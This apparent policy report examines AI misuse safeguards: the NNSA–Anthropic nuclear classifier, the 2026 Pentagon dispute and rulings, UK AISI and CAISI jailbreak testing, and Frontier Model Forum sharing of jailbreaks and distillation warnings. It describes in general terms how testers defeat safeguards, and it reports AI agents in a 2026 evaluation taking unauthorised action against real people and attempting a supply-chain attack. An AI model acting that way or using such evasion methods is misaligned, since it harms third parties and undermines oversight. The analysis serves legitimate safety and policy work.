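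However, public information can reveal a lot about how to design a nuclear weapon. *AI “Born Secret”?*, published by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed one on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government then classified his work.

This story supports both sides of the argument. If a student could design a weapon half a century ago, a chatbot may add little to what a determined person can already find. But the government evidently thought the finished design was more dangerous than the scattered facts behind it, and chatbots can quickly combine scattered facts into a coherent whole. Phillips also had only a design, and anyone who wants a weapon must still obtain the nuclear material and build the device.

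*Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), a Frontier Model Forum paper, describes access to high-quality nuclear material as the main bottleneck for a malicious actor, ahead of dangerous knowledge. The paper came out of a series of workshops that the FMF, the developers' industry body, held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, where specialists in AI and nuclear security discussed how AI might help attackers. It suggests that it might be better to focus on strengthening the physical and digital security of nuclear sites than on what AI models can do. This argument would be weaker in biology, where the materials are much cheaper and easier to get.

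The workshops did not compare the two obstacles directly. They covered the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities but left out weapon design, because the experts thought it hard to make progress on the subject without highly classified information. The claim about the bottleneck is thus an expert judgement made in passing, and the paper calls its analysis preliminary. The FMF's members would also benefit if responsibility moved from them to the operators of nuclear sites. The judgement may still be right, since a chatbot can't supply weapons-usable material, and nuclear sites have long protected it most strictly, with several independent barriers around each target.

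The paper is more specific about how AI could weaken those barriers. A model could piece together public documents to find weak points in a facility's layout or supply chain. Those documents were less of a risk when people had to request them one at a time and read them themselves. A model could also help plan an attack and compare ways of carrying it out, or write convincing messages to deceive staff or find an insider willing to help.

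A nuclear weapons classifier could miss someone planning a theft, who might ask about transport schedules, alarm systems or the people who work at a site without ever mentioning weapons physics. The FMF notes that in this area it is hard to identify nuclear knowledge that is harmful by itself, apart from the threat to the facility. The NNSA's indicators concern weapons development, and Anthropic's test measured detection of nuclear weapons queries. The planner's questions look more like those of any criminal studying a guarded building or a power station, so safeguards against cyberattacks and violent crime would have to catch them.

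The classifier is most likely to hold back people who have nuclear material, or a real prospect of getting it, but lack expertise. There are probably very few of them. A government with its own weapons programme has scientists, and it can run an open-weight model that no American company monitors. But a flag can be useful even when the answer would have done no harm. If someone keeps asking how to build a nuclear weapon, the authorities may want to know long before that person obtains any plutonium. The classifier may do more good by exposing intent than by withholding information, which is another reason to care about how many of its flags are false.

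### The 2026 dispute and the state of the partnership

When the pilot became public in November 2024, Axios noted that such testing partnerships might not survive the change of administration. This one lasted well into President Trump's second term, then ran into trouble because of a dispute over a different contract. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

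On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic had refused to give way, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Most had to stop immediately, but the Pentagon got six months to remove Claude from military platforms (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). The following Monday, the State, Treasury and Health departments said they had stopped (Daily Sabah, *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute*). That Thursday, the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic that it deemed the company and its products a supply chain risk, effective immediately. The government normally reserves that label for foreign adversaries, and Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) calls the move unprecedented.

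The order covered the NNSA because the agency belongs to the Department of Energy, though the quarrel had nothing to do with the nuclear classifier. In March, an NNSA spokesperson told Salem (2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*) that the department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". Neither side appears to have announced the review's outcome or said whether the joint work stopped.

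The classifier could keep running without the agency's permission, because it runs on Anthropic's own service and uses a list Anthropic already had. Red-teaming is more exposed to the order, because NNSA staff can't test Claude without using it. If the cooperation ended, the classifier would gradually go out of date. Anthropic could generate new prompts for new models and new kinds of request, but it would have no one with the secret knowledge to confirm the labels. The order did not stop the NNSA from working with other developers. Anthropic had hoped for such partnerships when it offered to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum.

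The government used two different statutes to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, with opposite results. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled against one of the designations and issued a permanent injunction. It found that the statute didn't allow the designation and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out on AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which relays reporting by Al Jazeera, adds that the California ruling also concerned the administration's wider ban.

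The second designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, a 2018 law on risks in government purchases. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* explains that the majority relied partly on restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude, which had stopped the model from doing tasks that government users requested. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude might fail to act when needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries and that it doesn't cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

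The majority's reading could affect other developers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the court did not require hostile intent, only that a supplier might limit functions the government considers necessary. Refusal training and classifiers that block answers both limit what a model will do. The case was about restrictions on the government's own uses, and a filter that stops members of the public from getting help with nuclear weapons is much less likely to draw objections from a defence department. Still, a company that sells to the Pentagon now has a reason to ask which of its safeguards might hinder a military customer.

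Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 18 November, the administration urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Until a court or the government changes the designation, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

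Other parts of the government have found ways to work with Anthropic again. In May the White House chief of staff approved an arrangement for the company to supply models to the National Security Agency, the electronic intelligence service, which is separate from the NNSA. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, citing the New York Times, says the exception was made because the newest chips were scarce and Anthropic's Mythos model could run on the older ones the agency had. *Anthropic Backs U.S. Genesis Mission With $150 Million to Expand Claude AI*, from the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape, reports that in October Anthropic promised $150 million over three years to give researchers at more than 15 federal agencies access to Claude. It says Anthropic also plans to work with federal laboratories on fusion energy and quantum computing, and it describes the October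 promise as an extension of a partnership with the Department of Energy that began in December 2025.

Together with the California injunction, this suggests that the department is no longer avoiding Anthropic altogether. But helping scientists with fusion research is different from advising a company on nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether the NNSA still tests Claude or still checks the classifier's labels.

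## What does government testing add to safeguards against biological and cyber misuse?

The NNSA helped Anthropic build a safeguard, whereas the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, mostly try to defeat existing ones. In 2025 they found weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, and both companies made fixes. UK AISI has published figures suggesting that the best-protected models have become much harder to misuse for biology, but by the end of 2025 its testers had defeated the safeguards of every system they had tried. American testing has since become more secretive and moved closer to the White House, so outsiders learn less from it.

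### What happens under a testing agreement

A testing agreement gives government staff access that ordinary customers don't have. As Anthropic explains in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), it gave both agencies early versions of its classifiers before deploying them. It also supplied several versions of its models, with protections ranging from none to the full set. It gave the testers documents on how the safeguards fit together, their known weaknesses, and exactly which requests the model should refuse.

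They could also see the score that the classifiers gave each attempt, whereas an ordinary attacker learns only whether an attempt worked. With the scores, testers can tell whether a small change brought a failed attempt closer to working, so they need fewer attempts.

The unprotected model helps testers work out whether a vague answer from the protected one comes from the safeguard or from simple ignorance.

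OpenAI gave UK AISI similar access, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The testers could also read the reasoning written by the AI systems that monitor conversations, and OpenAI turned off account bans so they could keep testing after being caught. It also disabled some safeguards during testing so they could examine parts of the system separately, which is one way to find out whether the same disguised request gets past several layers.

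The work on biological misuse began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again, with the two teams meeting roughly once a week. In response to more than a dozen detailed reports from the testers, OpenAI changed its products, fixed how it enforced its rules and trained some classifiers further. Testing the classifier alone would have missed some of the faults, because they lay in how OpenAI had configured the product and could let harmful material bypass moderation altogether.

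Anthropic patched some weaknesses individually, but it restructured its safeguards after one successful attack because a patch would have stopped only that attack. The agencies also advised Anthropic on how to monitor a model after release, how to respond quickly to new attacks, and where it needed more evidence for its assumptions about how attackers behave.

CAISI's best-documented finding concerns a different danger. In July 2025, it found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites and software on a user's behalf. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then found that combining the flaws with an attack on the AI model itself worked about half the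 time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

In this case the attacker targeted the customer, whereas safeguards against misuse are meant to stop customers from getting help with an attack. Hijacking one person's session is not catastrophic, but an agent with access to many people's accounts would be a valuable target.

### What the companies report and what the testers confirm

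Nearly all of these details come from the companies. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave the British institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards. *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), published by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, credits CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements". Both statements refer readers to the companies' posts for the specifics, and neither confirms any particular repair. The agencies had good reason not to publish working attacks, but without the agencies' own account of the weaknesses, outsiders can't tell how serious they were or how many remained.

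In its post, OpenAI also reports UK AISI's most favourable judgement of this work, that the full set of safeguards became substantially stronger over the collaboration. By the end, developing an attack that worked on many kinds of request took sophisticated techniques and triggered many flags, so a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing.

The number of flags an attack triggers may matter more than its difficulty. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack takes 300 flagged attempts to develop and the company closes an account after ten flags. The attacker needs 30 accounts, and each closure gives the company another chance to notice that the accounts belong to the same person. If the company records the flags but doesn't act on them, the attacker needs only one account. UK AISI worked with the bans turned off, so its tests could show how many flags an attack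 produced but not whether OpenAI would have acted on them in time.

The agencies can't be given credit for all of the improvement, because OpenAI ran three other testing campaigns totalling more than 5,000 hours and Anthropic pays members of the public who report flaws. The best evidence that the agencies contributed is the specific faults they found, especially the one that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards.

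Finding those faults may not have required secret knowledge of weapons. Anthropic values the agencies' national security expertise, but the successes it describes depended mainly on skill at breaking AI systems, and a good private team might have achieved some of them too. The company doesn't pay a government team, though it can still limit the team's access or end the arrangement.

### How hard are the safeguards to defeat?

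UK AISI published its own measurements in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, after two years of research on more than 30 systems. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests to a given model. Against one leading system, an expert took ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for biological misuse. Against another leading system, released six months later, the expert had to invent a new one, and finding and applying it took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

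The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations", but the measurement compares only two systems. The institute doesn't name them or say whether they came from the same developer. If they didn't, part of the difference may come from how much each company spent on safeguards. Spending matters, because the institute found that some recent systems could be bypassed with simple, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours.

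The two times also measure different kinds of work. Using an attack that somebody else had already developed took ten minutes. If the inventor of the seven-hour attack published it, the next person might also need only minutes to use it, until the company fixed the flaw. The safeguard's effectiveness therefore depends heavily on how quickly the company learns of an attack and responds.

Human effort may also become a less useful measure as testers automate their work. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can do the same, the difficulty of an attack will depend more on computing power and how many flagged attempts a company tolerates than on an expert's time.

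Biology is one of the most heavily defended areas, and UK AISI often found it much easier to defeat the same model's safeguards on other subjects. More capable models weren't reliably better protected. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, models' scores on a standard capability test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack. UK AISI concludes that protection depends mostly on the effort and money developers put into it.

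A successful jailbreak gives the attacker answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. This may get a beginner a much better plan without giving him the skill to carry it out. In another UK AISI study, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan for producing a virus (plausible range 2.8 to 7.9), compared with people who had only the internet. But in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, beginners with AI did no better at completing the core tasks.

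For cyberattacks, the most informative published test is UK AISI's spring 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The jailbreak took six hours to develop, The Decoder reports in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

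The six hours for cyber and seven for biology are not directly comparable because the models and requests differed. The missing final check matters more. Testers found a serious weakness and the company tried to repair it, but no one at the institute could say whether the repair had worked.

### From published tests to a confidential framework

The US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, signed the first American agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. That November, the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they then tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* records that they published a summary of the o1 findings and a more detailed technical report.

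CAISI added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. UK AISI signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes testing safeguards.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a separate process led by national security agencies. Developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other "trusted partners", according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. These partners may get a model well before the public does, so the review can end long before general release. The order rules out using this process as a compulsory licensing system.

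The order also directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. A model that reaches the benchmark's secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks its developer to submit it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside the government checks either decision.

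As publicly described, this process doesn't replace the earlier safeguard tests. It covers cyber capabilities, not biology, and it measures what a model could do for an attacker who had full use of it, while safeguard tests measure how hard it would be to get that use. A very capable model with strong safeguards may be harder to misuse than a less capable one with weak safeguards. The framework is confidential, so it may also include safeguard tests that the public doesn't know about.

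The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised its voluntary AI testing framework. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measurements or the date when companies would start using it. The next day, the administration told developers that open-weight models would not go through the tests, according to two people familiar with the discussions cited in The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*.

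That exclusion covers the models for which testing before release matters most, since their developers can't recall them afterwards. One argument for it is that the government has probably already seen similar capabilities in a closed model by the time an open one acquires them. But the gap is shrinking. In July 2026, UK AISI found that two leading open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

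Governments can also download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's permission. A joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI found that one such model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. A test like this can warn defenders even if it comes too late to change the model.

Testing before release could also show whether a safeguard in an open-weight model will last. In October 2026, UK AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked and did little damage to the models' other abilities, but further training could undo it. A developer that learns this before publishing the weights can still change its plans.

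### Who gets access to a model, and when

Ten days after the June order, the administration directed Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using its latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. AP reported that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply. The company said the potential security issue the government had raised didn't justify the step. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the administration to lift the directive, writing that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good". The interruption evidently didn't last, because Anthropic was adjusting Fable 5's biology filters by August.

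The government had some reason to worry about Mythos. A US official told AP that, during an exercise Anthropic ran with intelligence agencies, the model found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours. The official added that the model could not necessarily have exploited them that quickly.

The directive nevertheless showed companies that voluntary testing wouldn't protect them from compulsory restrictions. A developer might now worry that the government will use what it's shown to restrict the developer's product, but might also cooperate more readily in the hope of avoiding such an order. Published criteria would make either outcome easier to predict. In August, five Democratic senators warned of "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American models and called for legislation to make testing permanent, according to The Business Times.

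By September, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, cites Politico for this, which quoted an unnamed official as calling it "our policy with every new frontier model". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed the report.

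Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee but said the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the institute tested GPT-6 Astra before release. OpenAI had also submitted Astra for American review, so both countries can test the same model.

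The American government said it wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. That is a serious argument if a model can find flaws in those systems within hours, but the longer the American review takes, the less time partners have to test before release. If a company finishes a model 30 days before release and American reviewers take ten days, British testers have 20. If the Americans take all 30, the British can't report a weakness until the public already has the model. Even 30 days is short compared with the work on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which ran from May to August.

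Having one government go first also makes it harder for two agencies to check each other's results. A disagreement may expose a mistake if both examine the same version, but if the British examine a later one, it may only mean that the company changed the model in between.

The practice appears to have eased since then. UK AISI tested the next model in the series, Mythos 5.2, before its November release, but it isn't clear whether the Americans had reviewed it first or whether British testers will get the same access next time.

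### What secrecy and political control do to the results

In November, the American testing centre, by then called CAISSI, had no permanent director. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that one director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and that the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, is now also its acting director. CAISSI's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

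The centre has also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. Its staff report informally to the White House, which critics fear might lead officials to soften findings to please the industry. Others told AP that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Neither outcome has clearly happened yet.

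CAISSI still publishes some work. It and two security agencies wrote the October guidance on AI agents that break their operators' rules, which lists ten voluntary practices, according to ExecutiveGov. It also worked with Scale AI on the chemistry test released that month. Models generally answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%, according to FedScoop. Scale keeps the test data private so that developers can't train their models on it.

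That kind of secrecy protects the test. Publishing a working attack or an unrepaired flaw would also help attackers. But they would gain very little from knowing that a government had tested a certain model for three weeks, which kinds of misuse the testers examined, or whether the testers could check the repairs. UK AISI disclosed such details about GPT-5.5, including its failure to verify the final safeguards. The American framework allows even the existence of a test to stay secret.

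Companies can therefore choose what the public hears. CBS News reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disclosed that the company had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive". He may well be right, but a company with a bad result could say nothing. Without a list of reviewed models and some account of the findings, a statement that the government has reviewed a model is weak evidence that the model is safe.

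Even when test results stay private, users are safer if a government tester finds a flaw and the company fixes it. Secrecy mainly weakens the tests as evidence, and it also reduces the pressure on companies that are slow to fix flaws.

Political control is harder to guard against when the criteria are also secret. An administration could treat a minor weakness in one company's model as a threat and overlook a serious one in another's, and outsiders would have no standard to judge the decisions by. There is no public evidence that officials have changed a test result this way. But companies have reason to fear it after the February order against Anthropic, which grew out of an unrelated contract dispute.

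The Federation of American Scientists proposes a remedy that would keep the cyber benchmark classified. Research centres that work for the government and take no money from AI developers would act as outside assessors, and NIST would publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. Federal agencies would still make the final decisions. An extra assessment would take time, but these centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff.

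UK AISI needs companies' consent to test a model before release, and it now also has to consider the US government's wishes. Its trends report doesn't identify the systems with the weakest safeguards, so customers can't use it to avoid them. But naming them might have directed attackers to the easiest targets or made companies less willing to cooperate.

Testing also carries some risk. During a routine cyber evaluation at UK AISI in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute later examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software or suppliers they rely on. This was a malfunction rather than misuse, but testers who remove a model's protections still need strong protections around the test. The institute published an account of the incident and has since described changes to its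 security.

Congress may make some of this work compulsory. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access to certain models before release. Reviewers would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to examine chemical, biological, radiological and cyber dangers. Companies would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model.

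Under such a law, companies couldn't opt out of a review. But MeriTalk notes that a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, so the protection would depend on the NSA having enough qualified staff. Making the reviews compulsory would not by itself make the results public. The bill has gone to two House committees.

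## How does the Frontier Model Forum share information among developers?

When government testers find a way past one company's safeguards, they tell that company, but its competitors may have the same weakness without knowing it. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) runs a private channel through which its six members can warn one another about jailbreaks, attackers and dangerous new capabilities. Sharing is voluntary, and the FMF has not published the agreement that governs it. The FMF reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and other material, but not how much they exchanged or which safeguards improved as a result.

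### Who runs the Forum and pays for it

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the FMF on 26 July 2023, five days after the White House announced commitments in which companies promised to establish or join such a body. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the FMF's *Publications* page. The FMF therefore includes all of the first seven signatories of the commitments except Inflection.

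According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, the organisation identifies best practices and supports the development of standards, advances the science of AI safety and security, and helps information flow among governments, universities, civil society and industry. Its members fund this work through fees, and their representatives make up the board that oversees the executive director, Chris Meserole.

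Under US tax law, the FMF is a 501(c)(6), the category for trade associations and similar business groups. Such groups may lobby, but the FMF has a policy against it, though it still takes part in policy debates. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told a House subcommittee in June that he would not advocate specific measures. He then advised policymakers to build on existing information channels instead of creating new ones, and asked for clearer guidance on competition and export-control law. The advice may be sound, but it also suits the FMF, which runs one of those channels.

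He also testified that the FMF had allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations. $10 million would pay for about five laboratory trials like the one with beginners in 2025. The FMF's AI Safety Fund started its first round of research grants in April 2024 and announced new recipients in December 2025.

### Who can join

To join the FMF, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The FMF counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been widely available for at least 12 months. A developer can therefore trail the leader by most of a year and still qualify. The *Singapore Consensus* put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, so some of their developers could probably pass this test.

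According to its *Membership* page, the Frontier Model Forum also requires a company to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and to publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. The company must show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and that it supports outside evaluations and research. It must also take part in FMF activities and help pay for them for at least three years.

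xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI test its models, but it isn't an FMF member. Neither are Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI. It is unclear whether any of them has applied. The safety conditions help keep sensitive material away from companies that might mishandle it. They also mean that a developer with weak safeguards, which may need the warnings most, is the least likely to qualify for them.

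### What the 2025 agreement covers

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) spent about a year working with members' experts and lawyers on the scope and legal protections of its information-sharing agreement, according to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The FMF had already made sure that when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats it had detected, researchers at the other companies heard about them. Because this information was public, sharing it raised fewer legal problems than passing on a company's secrets.

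Vulnerabilities, one of the three categories in the March 2025 agreement, include data poisoning as well as jailbreaks. In data poisoning, somebody plants harmful material in a model's training data. If one developer found poisoned pages on a popular website, it could warn others that collect text from the same site.

The threats category covers attempts at unauthorised access or manipulation. A member could describe a group that breaks into accounts, its methods, or technical traces such as the network addresses it connects from. Another company could then search its own records for those addresses.

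The last category, capabilities of concern, includes a model's ability to act autonomously as well as its ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks. Suppose a company finds that its unreleased model can guide a beginner through a dangerous laboratory procedure, and it shares this finding with other developers. A competitor that expects to have a similar model in six months could use that time to prepare tests and classifiers.

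At least one case doesn't fit clearly into these categories. A would-be attacker may open an ordinary account, ask plain questions and get useful answers without a jailbreak. He hasn't gained unauthorised access, and it is debatable whether he has manipulated the model. The company could tell other members that its model gives dangerous answers, since that is a capability or a flaw. But it is unclear from the FMF's public definition of a threat whether the agreement lets the company share details about him. His identity may be the most useful thing to share, because he would have the same purpose when using another chatbot, even if its weaknesses were different.

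A finished safeguard, such as a working classifier, doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories either.

### What recipients may do with the information

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists the only nine purposes for which recipients may use what they learn.

| Permitted use | What a recipient may do |
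|---|---|
| Threat detection | Improve systems that spot threats and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe model development | Improve safety training, for instance with artificial examples that address a known gap |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures for particular threats in advance |
| Model evaluations | Design safety and security tests, including red-teaming |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
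| Safety research | Advance research that supports responsible development and independent evaluation |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures for AI safety and security |
| Monitoring | Improve systems that detect odd behaviour, unauthorised access or possible misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in the recipient's own systems |

Several of these overlap, and a single jailbreak could be useful for most of them. A company might try it on its own model, generate a thousand variations, keep some back for testing, and train the model to refuse the rest.

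The restriction to safety is easy to follow when the information is a jailbreak, because jailbreaks have little commercial value to an honest competitor. Information about capabilities is harder to confine to safety work. A company that learns how well a rival's unreleased model finds software flaws also learns something about the rival's progress. Its managers might then release their own model sooner without mentioning what they heard. The FMF's list forbids that use, but its May brief describes no audit to detect it or penalty for it.

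The FMF says its legal and technical arrangements keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law, which limits what rivals may tell one another. It hasn't explained how the arrangements do this. Its public documents also don't mention a deadline for warning other members or a minimum amount of information each must share. Since sharing is voluntary, a company could apparently sign the agreement, receive other members' warnings and send none of its own.

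### Why the Forum separates sharing from reporting

If a customer jailbreaks a model and uses it to attack a water company, the developer closes the account, works out what happened and helps limit the damage. The FMF calls this incident response. If a law requires it, the developer also notifies a government body, which is incident reporting. Information sharing means telling other developers about the jailbreak so that they can check their own models.

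Members can share information even when no incident has occurred, for example about a near miss or a flaw that their own testers found before anyone exploited it. Incident reporting, by contrast, starts when an event meets a set definition, and information normally flows only from the company to the authority. The Frontier Model Forum stated in slides for a May 2026 workshop at the standards agency NIST that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

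The FMF does not want sharing information to create a duty to report it, because that could discourage companies from sharing. Warning competitors mostly benefits the competitors and their users. If the warning could also lead to a regulator's investigation, a company's lawyers would have good reason to advise silence, especially about a near miss that nobody else had noticed. Neither the regulator nor the other developers would then learn of the problem.

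The opposite risk is that companies could deal with a serious incident privately among themselves and treat that as enough. A law can avoid both problems by basing the duty to report on the incident itself. A developer whose model helped to attack a water company would then have to report the attack whether or not it had told its competitors, while a developer that shared a harmless near miss would not have to report it. The FMF accepts formal reporting for incidents that meet a clear threshold, so its position is compatible with such a law.

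The FMF also recommends that reporting laws use precise definitions, developed with help from the companies that would have to report, and set deadlines that leave time for analysis. Broad definitions could leave a regulator with too many trivial reports, and a company that must explain a failure within hours may get the explanation wrong. But narrow definitions and long deadlines would also reduce the burden on the FMF's members. A law could address the timing problem by requiring a short notice first and a full analysis later.

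### What members have shared so far

The fullest public account is the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, published nearly a year after the agreement. By then, members had shared security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. A repository is more useful than a single example because developers can test each new model against the whole collection to see which attacks still work.

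The FMF also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity, including guidance on how models should respond and datasets for testing whether they follow it. Shared guidance is useful because a malicious user needs only one company's model to answer.

The FMF promised to say more about these resources later in the year. By September 2026, its publications page listed nothing about dual-use prompts, though it had added briefs on testing models in several languages and on AI agents that use biological tools. The FMF may have decided the resources were too dangerous to publish. It plans to share some material only with trusted organisations because the information could help an attacker.

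The February update does not mention Anthropic's nuclear classifier. Anthropic offered in August 2025 to share its approach through the FMF, so other members may have received it, but the FMF has not said so in either of its 2026 accounts of the sharing programme.

In May the Frontier Model Forum went further and stated that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gave no examples. The claim is plausible, since a company that receives a list of working jailbreaks would almost certainly learn something from it. But the Forum depends on its members' fees, so it has an incentive to describe the programme as a success.

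The claim would be much easier to judge with information on how many items members have shared, which members supplied them, how quickly the warnings arrived, and which safeguards changed. The number of items alone could mislead, because a repository of 10,000 near-identical jailbreaks may be less useful than one new method. If a single company supplied nearly everything, the programme would depend on that company's willingness to keep sharing. UK AISI found that an attacker can apply a known jailbreak in minutes, so a warning that takes a month may arrive after the damage is done.

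The FMF could answer most of these questions without helping attackers by publishing figures that don't describe an attack. These could include the number of distinct flaws members reported each year, the typical delay between discovery and warning, and the number of cases in which a recipient changed a safeguard. The FMF could also state how many of the six members contributed, without naming them.

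### Adversarial distillation

In April 2026, the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported, citing people familiar with the effort, that the three companies were sharing information through the FMF to detect adversarial distillation. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It is a cheap way to transfer skills from a large model to a smaller one with little loss of performance, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Developers often distil their own models and sometimes let customers do so. Distillation becomes adversarial when someone does it against the developer's terms, typically by collecting the model's answers on a very large scale.

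Distillation raises a safety concern because the student may acquire the teacher's abilities without its protections. The teacher's classifiers and account monitoring run on its developer's computers, so they don't carry over to the student. Whoever trains the student can also leave out the teacher's refusals. Meserole told Congress that foreign rivals could use distillation to speed up their own AI development, and that state-linked attackers could then use the results against the United States. He added that if the developer of a distilled model releases it openly, anyone can misuse it without being stopped by safeguards.

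Sharing information could help developers catch distillers who spread their work across several companies. Suppose a distiller needs three million answers, and each company investigates any customer who collects more than two million. The distiller could avoid investigation by taking one million answers from each of three companies. If the companies compared payment details or network addresses, they might recognise the three customers as a single operation.

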